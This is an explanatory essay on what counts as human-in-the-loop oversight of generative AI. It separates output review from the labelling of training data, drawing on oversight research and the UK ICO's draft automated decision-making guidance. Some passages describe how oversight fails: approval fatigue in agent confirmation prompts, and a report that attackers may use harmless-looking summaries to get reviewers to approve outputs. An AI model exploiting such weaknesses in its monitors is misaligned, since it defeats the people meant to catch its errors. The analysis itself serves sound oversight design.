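# What counts as human-in-the-loop oversight of generative AI, and why training data labelling by the general public does not

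## What does "human in the loop" mean, and why does it have two meanings?

"Human in the loop" means that a person takes part in the operation of an automated system. Control engineers, military planners and machine-learning researchers all use the phrase, but they have come to mean different things by it. In the oversight sense, a person must act on the system's output before it takes effect, as when an editor approves an article drafted by a program. In the machine-learning sense, people supply the data or feedback from which a model learns, for instance by tagging photographs or picking the better of two answers. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or proposed actions on request, involves people in both ways, often at opposite ends of the process.

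### From training to release

A language model begins as a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. In the initial training, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text. The network predicts the next fragment, and a program compares the prediction with the actual fragment, then adjusts the values slightly to improve the prediction next time. After enough rounds, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. People contribute to this stage mainly by having written the text, and most don't know they have contributed. The developer's staff choose and filter the sources.

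A network that continues text does not yet answer questions well, so the developer tunes it. Writers compose good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the network on them. Other people read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. Researchers call the record of these choices preference data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer fits a scoring function to the choices and tunes the network towards answers that score highly. Anyone who tags, ranks, writes or corrects such examples is a labeller. Some labellers are contracted specialists. Others come from the general public, and a few of these are users who click a thumbs-up without thinking of it as labelling.

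Then the model goes into use. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use two terms from the EU's AI Act, "provider" for whoever develops the system and "deployer" for whoever uses it under their own authority. Suppose a city housing office is the deployer and uses a model to answer tenants' letters. When a tenant writes in about arrears, the model drafts a reply. That draft is an output, one particular thing the system has produced. Every output has a release point, the moment it takes effect. A letter's release point is when it is sent, and a piece of code's is when a programmer merges it. Before the reply is sent, a housing officer may read it, rewrite it or discard it. Or the software may send it immediately, without anyone checking it.

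People can become involved again after the release point. If the tenant clicks a button to say that the letter didn't help, the provider may add the click to the data for the next round of tuning, but this does not recall the letter. The labellers who ranked sample answers before the model went into use finished their work before the letter existed.

### Three histories of one phrase

In control engineering, the loop was a real circuit. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target, an actuator makes a change, and the sensor measures again. McRuer and Krendel (1962), in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, described a closed-loop control system made up of a machine and a human operator who actively takes part. A pilot who reads the instruments and moves the stick is part of such a circuit, and if the pilot lets go, the circuit is open. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five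 years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three fifteen-year phases. Researchers worked first on displays and controls, then on models of the whole loop with the operator inside it, and finally on computers that help the operator make or carry out decisions.

Once computers could close the control loop by themselves, operators began to supervise them, an arrangement engineers named supervisory control. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, quotes a definition in which operators program a computer from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the process. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) describes industrial control rooms of this kind, where the operator "can become part of the control loop by switching to manual control". This wording implies that an operator who only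 watches is not yet in the loop.

"In the loop" also has an everyday meaning, which causes confusion. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a colleague whom others "keep in the loop" merely receives information, and nobody normally expects that colleague to act. A manager who gets a monthly digest of a chatbot's conversations is in the loop in this sense. But a pilot is in a control loop, where information flows to the person and instructions flow back.

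In debates about weapons, the engineer's description came to be about whether a machine needs a person's permission to act. The US Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan*, a 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. In 2012 Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into three classes that many later writers have used. With a human in the loop, a person must start the use of force. With a human on the loop, the robot selects targets and fires while an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, the robot does both without any human input.

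Not every official text uses this vocabulary. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), noted that the US directive on autonomous weapons used the term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" where campaigners would say "on the loop". The 2023 version of the directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 do mention the loop. They are quoted in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV in June 2026. The principles describe current practice as "human in the loop" systems, in which a human initiates actions, and look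 ahead to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor.

Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a British training card on military ethics, shows that whether a human is in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes. Its example is an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot identifies a track on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and works out the interception. A human is in the loop if it includes the decision to launch, but not if it covers only the guidance. The same applies to the housing office. If the loop covers the whole life of the model, thousands of labellers are in it, but if it covers only the reply to one tenant, there may be nobody.

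Rahwan traces the machine-learning meaning from supervisory control through human-computer interaction, where designers built interfaces that could determine when to involve the user. Researchers then applied the idea to systems that learn. Rahwan's simplest example is a worker who labels data for a training algorithm. Someone who marks an email as spam is likewise one of many humans in the loop of a spam filter. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) defines the field's purpose as training an accurate prediction model at minimum cost with the help of human knowledge. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) reviews ways of introducing people into each step of the machine-learning lifecycle. Neither aim requires anyone to approve a particular result before it takes effect.

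Rahwan recognised that "human in the loop" covers two different jobs. The human may improve a system by making its classifications more accurate or its learning faster, or may regulate it by spotting and correcting misbehaviour and by being accountable for the harm it causes. In his example of regulation, a credit-scoring system turns down an adult because of a wrongly entered age, and a clerk notices the mistake from the applicant's photograph.

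*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the user of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, as combining the human roles from all three fields. The user has a duty to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and a duty to authorise consequential actions, as in the weapons debate. The provider may also use the clicks that approve those actions to train the next model, as in machine learning. An approval can therefore be both a control and a label, which explains much of the confusion over the term.

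### In, on and over the loop

The prepositions at least have fairly stable meanings where people discuss systems in operation:

- A human **in the loop** must act before the system's output or action can take effect.
- A human **on the loop** watches a system that runs by default and can stop or change what it does.
- A human **over the loop** has strategic oversight of the system but no detailed control of its single actions.

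According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), approval by a person in the loop suits discrete decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, while supervision by a person on the loop suits processes too fast for someone to approve every step. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

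None of these positions describes a labeller. The scale measures how close a person is to a running system's decisions, so it does not cover someone who ranked sample answers before deployment. When a machine-learning researcher calls that person a human in the loop, "in" therefore no longer contrasts with "on" and means little more than "involved".

### What current definitions cover

Current definitions of "human in the loop" vary by publisher. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes human feedback or intervention as part of a system's operation, with people guiding the system, correcting errors or making final decisions. It does not mention labelling, though "feedback" is broad enough to include it.

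IBM's explainer, Stryker's *What is human-in-the-loop?*, uses both meanings. It first describes a person who takes part in the operation, supervision or decision-making of an automated system, and then discusses audit trails, overrides and the EU's rules on human oversight. But its three examples of how human-in-the-loop works are all training methods: labelling data for supervised learning, RLHF, and active learning, in which people label the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. A manager who read only the first half could believe the company was buying supervision when it was buying annotation.

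*Human In The Loop*, an entry from the engineering association IEEE, is more explicit about how broad the term is. It covers both annotators and reviewers, whether they work in training, evaluation or active operation. It therefore includes crowd workers who tag data on Amazon Mechanical Turk as well as clinicians who make the final decision on a flagged image. Companies that sell labelling tend to mention it first. LXT's *Human-in-the-loop*, a vendor's page that is evidence only of how the industry uses the term, lists data annotation first and model training next, and mentions further down that editors review and correct generated text.

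| Definition | Includes labelling of training data? | Includes checks on outputs in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | Not mentioned | Yes: people correct errors and make final decisions |
| Stryker (IBM) | Yes: all three worked examples | Yes: people approve, pause or override |
| IEEE | Yes, including crowd work | Yes: reviewers and clinicians |
| LXT | Yes, first on the list | Yes: editors of generated text |

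Academic writing also merges the two meanings. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines the human-in-the-loop approach as a set of "human oversight mechanisms", then discusses feedback during training. Mitchell and colleagues, who worry more than most about the quality of oversight, call human-in-the-loop a common approach to human oversight and include data labelling among the human's tasks.

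### What turns on the ambiguity

In the tenant example, suppose the software sends the reply about arrears with the wrong deadline, and no officer reads it first. When the tenant complains, the housing office answers that its system has humans in the loop. This is true in the machine-learning sense if the provider employed labellers to rank sample answers, but the tenant will take it to mean that an officer read the reply.

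Wilson and colleagues call the use of such language to put a system in the best light "humanwashing", on the model of greenwashing. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask whether the setting is training or inference, the stage at which a trained model produces its results. If it is inference, they would then ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is of it. Their argument is conceptual and leaves close study of real deployments to later work, so it shows that the ambiguity is open to abuse but not how often anyone abuses it. The test is still a good one, because it takes a single question that an honest supplier can answer at once.

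Wilson and colleagues go further than the housing office example requires and argue that the loop is a poor metaphor for decision systems altogether. Unlike an instruction in a control circuit, which flows back to the machine, a decision does not routinely flow back to the sources of the information behind it. They do accept that the learning process contains a loop, in which people give feedback, the model changes, and people respond to the changed model. The machine-learning usage is therefore, if anything, the more literal of the two. But they add that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight", and that systems which learn interactively from people are far from deployment in consequential settings. That last claim fits generative AI badly because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, developers commonly train modern language-model systems with human feedback, and those systems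 are in wide use.

The machine-learning sense is a legitimate technical usage. Researchers have used it for years with a clear meaning, and some have also used the word "oversight". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by having people compare pairs of video clips one or two seconds long. The contractors received one or two sentences of instructions and took three to five seconds over an average comparison. The paper calls the person making the comparisons a "human overseer" and counts it a success that the method cuts "the cost of human oversight", with feedback on less than one per cent of the agent's interactions. That is sensible for teaching an agent to do a backflip, but a tenant who has been sent a letter with the wrong deadline would want to know what happens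 to the outputs nobody reviews, and whether anyone could have stopped the letter.

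## What must a person be able to do for their involvement to count as oversight?

A language model drafts a letter for a local council, telling a claimant that her housing benefit will fall because her earnings have risen. A benefits officer checks the claim file and finds that the model has treated one month's overtime as a permanent pay rise, so she cancels the reduction and rewrites the letter before it goes out. Almost everyone would agree that she has overseen the model's output. It is harder to say which features of the arrangement make this oversight, and which the council could change and still have oversight.

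### Gate, switch and overseer

Baum and Laux distinguish the gate from the switch by what would happen if the person did nothing. A person is in the loop if the process cannot "effectively" produce an output without them. They chose "effectively" to cover sign-off. If the council's software holds every letter until an officer approves it, the model can write a draft without her, but the draft has no effect. She is therefore in the loop, even if her approvals become routine.

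Suppose the council changes a setting so that the software posts each letter at five o'clock unless the officer stops it. She is now on the loop, even though she still reads the same letters. If she falls ill at lunchtime, the afternoon's letters go out unread instead of waiting for her.

Older classifications do not capture this change. On the scale of automation levels by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Baum and Laux discuss, the computer carries out its suggestion at level five if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. On the scale, this is one more step towards machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in the kind of role the person has.

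An officer on the loop who reads a letter, finds nothing wrong and lets it go has made no causal difference to that letter. Baum and Laux still see value in her reading it, because she would have stopped the letter if it had been wrong. Much of effective oversight consists of watching closely and holding back when nothing needs correcting.

As with the pilot and the air-to-air missile, a person's position depends on the decision in question, and one person can hold several positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car, the driver is in the loop for lane changes because they must confirm each one. The car picks its own route around traffic, but the driver can override it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

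Being in the loop or on the loop does not by itself amount to oversight. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system consciously and intervene if necessary, and who is in a position to do so, in order to reduce the AI's risks substantially. They admit that "substantially" is hard to define because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". Still, the definition excludes some common arrangements, such as an officer in the loop who clicks "approve" without reading, or someone on the loop who has a stop button but no training.

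### When the person can act

Baum and Laux divide work on the loop by when it happens. In the synchronous mode, a person watches the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews logs from time to time, and any correction affects what the system does next. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system runs, such as which actions it may take without asking.

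A review can be delayed and still be synchronous, provided the reviewer can act on each output before it takes effect. If the council holds a day's letters overnight and an officer reads the batch before releasing it in the morning, Baum and Laux call this "synchronous with latency". If the letters go out at night and she reads copies in the morning, the review is asynchronous, even if she reads just as carefully. The European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) likewise treats the period before an output takes effect as the critical window for intervention.

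Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied asynchronous review in a university statistics course. For three months, eight tutors reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students, each giving feedback on at least five conversations a week. The students had already read the answers by then, and the course used the tutors' feedback to update the assistant only once. The tutors disliked the repetition and remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, even after the researchers had redesigned the interface. Their doubt was reasonable, since the logs were anonymous and no tutor could use them to correct a particular student's misunderstanding. A study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common these reactions are.

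Anticipatory control raises a different difficulty. Every design choice limits what a system does later, so an engineer who settled the model's architecture years ago might claim to be overseeing today's letters. Baum and Laux exclude this with three conditions that must hold together:

- The person acts on a live process, at some point between the system's first deployment and its retirement.
- The limits apply to a particular setting, not to the system's behaviour in general.
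- The person can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits. Baum and Laux consider this the most important condition.

The head of the benefits service exercises anticipatory control if they tell the software never to cut a benefit by more than £20 a week without an officer's approval, read the logs every month and adjust the limit. If nobody can revisit the limit during the system's life, setting it counts as design. Labellers also shape a model's behaviour in advance, so the same distinction applies to their work.

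Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, develop the anticipatory mode for AI agents. Their example is a "Secretary Agent" that sorts messages, drafts routine replies and declines minor requests for the head of a research group, handling dozens of items an hour. If the group head approves every action, she loses the time she hoped to save. If she only reviews the general pattern afterwards, her oversight is too coarse to protect commitments such as keeping unpublished work confidential.

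Baum and colleagues propose that the supervisor first write down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter over to her. The agent then works within them, and she later inspects its logs and revises the rules. They take this structure from Sheridan's account of supervisory control, in which a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the computer, monitors, intervenes and learns from the result. People monitor badly over long periods, and constant monitoring defeats the purpose of having an agent, so the proposal puts most of the supervisor's effort into planning, teaching and learning. They mean it to supplement real-time intervention, not replace it.

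Their argument is philosophical rather than experimental, but it seems right that a person can control an agent in this way. However, she controls only the agent's general conduct. An email that meets no escalation condition goes out before she has seen it, so nobody has overseen that email.

### What makes oversight effective

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions from the purpose of oversight, which it takes to be mainly the mitigation of risk. A person can reliably mitigate a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and they know the action is needed (epistemic access), are able to carry it out (self-control) and want to take it (fitting intentions).

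Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A mere observer lacks it, as does someone who has only "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that their workplace routinely ignores. How much power is enough depends on the setting. Someone overseeing a factory robot might need a stop button, whereas someone reviewing the recommendations of a tool that assesses university applications might only need to be able to disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the provider.

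Epistemic access is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would lead to. Self-control is the ability to decide on any of the available courses of action and follow it through. Someone who is badly short of sleep may lack it, and so may a well-rested person in a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. Fitting intentions are intentions that suit the role. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. This person makes the outcome worse despite having power, knowledge and self-control.

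On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore sum up effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. So an organisation can't make a powerless reviewer morally responsible by putting her name on a form.

They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague, because different settings need different amounts of power and knowledge. This makes the definition adaptable, but a council would still have to decide how much is enough for a benefits letter. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design. A stimulating task helps people stay attentive, and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, though no designer can rule out ill will.

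In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the task layer, where an AI system and its users do a job, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that job and intervene. An overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effect. In their hospital example, a radiologist notices that an AI tool has made a false finding, judges it a danger to the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

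To monitor well, an overseer needs access to the relevant signs, and has to notice them and interpret them correctly. Any of these steps can fail. In the council's case, the payslip that exposes the overtime error might be missing from the system, it might be on a tab that the officer never opens, or she might read it without knowing how the rules treat overtime. The claimant gets the same wrong letter each time, but the council would need a different remedy for each failure.

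Gaube and colleagues also recognise oversight beyond single outputs. A developer who notices over several weeks that a model's performance is slipping, and eventually retrains it, exercises what they call systemic oversight. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In their scheme, only real-time oversight stops or changes a single output before it does harm.

### The five tests

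The five tests below combine the conditions in these works and narrow them to the oversight of outputs. None of the works contains a short list that a manager could apply to one person and one output.

| Test | What the person needs | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | A view of the particular output and the information needed to check it | Sterz and colleagues on epistemic access; Gaube and colleagues on available information |
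| Timing | A chance to act before the release point | Baum and Laux on synchronous review; EDPS on the critical window |
| Power | A working means to change or stop the output | Sterz and colleagues on causal power; Baum and Laux on preventing, modifying and overriding |
| Competence | Enough knowledge of the subject and the system to judge the output | Gaube and colleagues on skills and expertise; Baum and Laux on preparation |
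| Charge | The assigned task of checking, and answerability for doing it | Gaube and colleagues on explicit assignment |

Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because, they reason, a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and their other conditions already cover both. They add that someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective, if they can be effective at all. This section treats competence separately because an organisation can check an officer's training before it gives her the job, but cannot easily check what she will understand about a letter she has not yet seen.

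Charge is the most contestable of the five. Gaube and colleagues insist that oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that organisations must designate and train people for it. Faas and colleagues make the weaker claim that oversight is a deliberate and "often" explicitly assigned activity, while the working definition in Sterz and colleagues does not mention assignment. Charge is included here because, without it, people cannot rely on anyone having checked, and nobody has to explain a missed error.

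The timing test is stricter than the standards in some of the sources. Sterz and colleagues count reversing a faulty decision as oversight, and Gaube and colleagues count retraining. Both can be very useful, but neither is a check on output that has already been released.

The list leaves out self-control and fitting intentions because they can change from day to day, while the tests describe the position an organisation puts someone in. An officer can pass all five tests and still miss an error through tiredness or indifference. How often reviewers who pass the tests miss errors is an empirical question.

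The agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than it looks. Kevin Baum is an author of five of them: *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, the framework by Sterz and colleagues, the framework by Gaube and colleagues, the paper on anticipatory oversight and the tutoring study. Markus Langer is an author of four of those five, and EDPS takes its conditions for effectiveness from Sterz and colleagues. The tests therefore rest largely on the thinking of one circle of researchers. Their reasoning is careful, but it lacks the support that separate groups would give it by reaching the same conditions independently.

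### One letter, one change at a time

The officer who caught the overtime error passes all five tests. She had the letter and the claim file in front of her before the letter went out. The software let her rewrite it, she knew the benefit rules, and checking letters was her job. Now suppose the council changes only one of these conditions.

A person must be able to see the output they are overseeing. The officer's screen shows that 140 letters are ready and that the software has detected no problems. She can release the batch or hold it. Nothing on the screen would lead her to the overtime error, so she is not overseeing that letter, whatever her training and authority. A short summary of each letter would help a little, but she would then be checking the summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect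 attackers to exploit this weakness with harmless-looking summaries that a reviewer will approve.

The letters go out overnight and the officer reads them the next morning. She can telephone the claimant, apologise and send a correction, but the first letter has already had its effect. If the benefit will not fall until the end of the month, she can still stop the reduction, so her review comes in time to oversee the payment but not the letter. The council therefore needs to identify a release point, after which an officer can no longer intervene, for each action the model triggers.

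**Power.** An override is a pseudo-option if using it changes nothing, as when the officer reads the letter in time and types her objection into a comment box, but the software posts the letter anyway. A real override can become a pseudo-option if managers discourage its use. EDPS describes how Poland's employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had formal authority to change a person's category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and too little training, so lack of power was not the only obstacle to oversight.

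**Competence.** Suppose the council gives the job of checking the AI-drafted letter to a temporary worker who writes well but has never dealt with housing benefit. He corrects the grammar and softens the tone. He is competent to oversee the letter's tone, but he can't tell that the benefit amount is wrong.

Long use of a system can also make a person less competent to oversee it. Baum and Laux distinguish people who could reach their judgement independently from people whose judgement depends on how the system represents the world. They describe a hospital clinician whose sense of which patients are in danger has gradually adapted to an early-warning system's predictions. The clinician can still override the system, but has lost some of the independence that makes an override valuable. An officer who has learned the overtime rules mainly from the model's drafts could likewise mistake the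 model's error for the rule.

**Charge.** A person's involvement counts as oversight only if checking is their job. Suppose nobody at the council has the job of checking letters, but a post room clerk who used to work in benefits happens to read this one, spots the error and pulls it out. The outcome for the claimant is the same as if an officer had checked the letter. But the council cannot claim to oversee its letters, because the clerk had no duty to read this one and may not read the next.

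Assigning the task to several people can diffuse responsibility for it. Gaube and colleagues identified this risk when they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers. In the council, two officers might each release a letter believing the other had checked the figures.

Some changes leave the oversight intact. If the council sends letters at five o'clock unless the officer stops them, and she has time to read each one before then, she still passes all five tests. She oversees the letters as well as before while she is at her desk, but the arrangement is more fragile because letters now go out when she is absent instead of being held.

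A person can also pass the tests on paper and achieve very little. EDPS describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019 and matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the resulting debt notices, and EDPS judges that they had the theoretical power and understanding to override them. Many processed the notices without proper review because management had set targets for volume. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the staff lacked fitting intentions, largely because of the targets.

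### Is the person who approves an overseer?

Much of the technical literature treats required approval as the standard example of oversight. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build AI agents, discusses oversight and "approval gates" under one heading. It lists three common patterns: the agent pauses for approval before each consequential action, acts and then presents the result for inspection, or runs freely until a warning sign makes it stop and ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also describes user confirmation as part of structured human oversight. Its examples include OpenAI's Operator, an agent that asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email.

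This usage makes sense because, if the officer must approve each letter, it isn't sent when she does nothing. A tired or absent approver therefore causes a backlog, rather than letting errors through as a tired or absent supervisor on the loop would. An approver also satisfies the causal side of oversight about as fully as anyone can, since no output takes effect without her approval.

Baum and Laux disagree. They hold that oversight is external to the chain of events that produces a decision, and that an overseer can intervene without taking part in every case. In their view, an approver is part of that process, which cannot run without her. She can oversee it only if she also has a second role in which she stands back and corrects it. They argue that taking part makes her familiar with the work but may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. Evidence from approval-based systems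 supports this worry. The Singapore Consensus reports that both Perplexity and Anthropic identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, because users who see many confirmation prompts begin to approve without scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step towards it is safe.

Approval fatigue shows that approvers can stop overseeing, but not that an attentive approver was never an overseer. For that stronger claim, Baum and Laux rely on the premise that oversight is external by definition. Without that premise, their definition of a human overseer would, on its face, include an officer who is trained for the task, reads each letter and can refuse it. Someone could accept the distinction between gates and switches, reject the premise, and call her an overseer.

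The disagreement also shrinks once one specifies the process, as Baum and Laux recommend. The officer must approve the letter before it is sent. But the model drafts the text without her and she can override it, so she is on the loop for the drafting. Gaube and colleagues, who include both Baum and Laux, use a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report as their example of real-time oversight. They explain that their framework describes roles, not individuals, so the radiologist can be both a user in the task layer and an overseer.

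Under the five tests, compulsory approval is neither necessary nor sufficient for oversight. A council that reports that an officer approves every letter has given evidence about timing and some evidence about power. It still has to show that she sees the claim file, understands the rules and has the task of checking the contents rather than keeping the queue moving.

Those two tasks can conflict when one person is responsible for both. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and must also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager can do one duty well only by doing the other badly. A benefits officer with a daily target faces a similar conflict, because every letter she stops takes time.

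Baum and Laux offer two remedies for cases where nobody else can take over the checking. One is to add an independent person at another level, such as a team leader who has no letters target and looks for patterns in what the officers approve. The other is to design the software to reveal disagreement, for example by calculating the benefit separately by fixed rules and showing the officer any difference from the model's figure before she decides. They accept that neither remedy removes the conflict. The team leader may notice in March that officers have been approving overtime errors since January, but only the officer can stop today's letter. To do that, she needs enough time to read it and a manager who will not hold a refusal against her.

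## What do laws and regulators accept as human involvement?

If a British council lets software cut someone's housing benefit without meaningful human involvement, it takes on extra legal duties. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives the most direct official account of what counts as "meaningful" in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), published on 31 March 2026. The central chapter is *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

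The chapter interprets Article 22A of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Parliament introduced the article through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) gives 5 February 2026 as the start date of the new rules. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rules on automated decision-making apply only if the decision also has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The ICO's examples of decisions that qualify include setting the amount of a benefit and refusing an online credit application. Recommending a film usually does not qualify.

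None of this depends on whether the system is generative. A chatbot that tells a tenant the housing office's opening hours makes no decision about her. But if a model uses a claimant's payslips to calculate a cut to her benefit and writes the letter that puts it into effect, the council has to ask whether anyone was meaningfully involved in the decision.

If someone was, the ADM rules don't apply. If nobody was, the council may often still automate the decision, but it must tell the claimant about it and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". So British law does not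 generally require a human in the loop, but it sets a standard that an organisation must meet before it can treat a decision as a human one.

### The ICO's criteria

For involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the person to:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
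- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive. The ICO expects the person to apply it to every decision about an individual, and therefore rejects ad hoc spot checks. If the benefits officer reads one letter in twenty, she may be meaningfully involved in that decision, and the council might learn from her checks that its model mishandles overtime. But the other nineteen claimants have still received solely automated decisions.

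The person must also be involved before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. The ICO uses "must" for this timing requirement and "should" for the list above. It usually reserves "must" for legal requirements.

One of its examples concerns an employee who keeps arriving late. The clocking-in system flags the lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, even though the case began with an automated flag. In another example, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets their pay for each shift. This is solely automated because nobody reviews or adjusts the figure.

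The criteria largely overlap with the tests of sight, timing, power and competence. They do not include whether checking is the person's assigned job, though the ICO expects organisations to record how the human took part.

The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May and will withdraw the older guidance once it has finalised the new version. The new guidance will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A council that plans to rely on the draft wording should check whether a final version has replaced it.

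### Designers, data entry and labellers

The ICO says that merely designing or building a system is not meaningful involvement, because design happens "long before any real-world decisions are made about people" and cannot alter a specific outcome. It also says that a significant decision is still automated if a person only enters the data and the system then makes the decision.

The ICO does not mention data labelling, but its reason for excluding designers applies with little adjustment to labellers who finished ranking sample answers before the claimant's letter existed. The ICO does not count even the clerk who types in her payslips as human involvement, although the clerk is handling her case.

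Some labelling happens while a system is in use, as when a tenant clicks a thumbs-down on a reply, so "long before" does not always describe it. But the timing matters to the ICO only because the designer can no longer affect the outcome, and a tenant who clicks after the reply has been given cannot affect it either.

A provider could make a better objection based on the ICO's treatment of simple rules. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software then accepts or rejects each card, the ICO considers that a human made the decision, even though nobody looked at the individual payment. The provider could argue that labellers similarly set the rule that a language model applies.

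The comparison fails because anyone who knows the card rule can work out in advance what will happen to any given card. A labeller's preference for one sample letter over another does not determine what should happen to a claimant with a month of overtime. The model has to evaluate her personal information to reach an outcome, and the ICO treats that kind of evaluation as the system's own decision. This conclusion about labelling is an inference from the ICO's reasons, and the ICO could treat labelling differently in its final guidance or in the code.

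### Rejections that nobody considered

The ICO had already found the standard hard to meet in practice. It reported on automated recruitment the same day it published the draft. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) says the evidence came from more than 30 employers who had volunteered to talk to the ICO. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* dates that evidence to between March 2025 and January 2026.

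The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that most of the employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. A typical tool analyses a candidate's written application or skills test and scores the candidate for "fit". The recruiter sets the weight of each trait, such as adaptability. Hiring managers then look at the scores on a dashboard and select by hand who goes forward, so on this description a human decides about every candidate.

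The ICO found that managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Its case study describes a tool that marks each candidate red, amber or green and lets the manager read the candidate's responses. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may read some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, so these were solely automated decisions even though a human clicked the button.

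This manager had nearly everything an organisation can provide: the answers were on the screen, the training covered them, and no rejection took effect until the manager acted. The ICO still looked at what the manager did with each candidate. In that respect it is stricter than the five tests, which describe the position an organisation puts someone in. Within a single hiring round, some candidates can therefore get a human decision, as the green candidate who was offered an interview did, while others, such as the red candidate in the same queue, do not.

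In a contrasting example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and responses, along with other material such as CVs, then decides whether each candidate should progress. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. Employers who cannot work this way may automate, but must then apply the legal safeguards.

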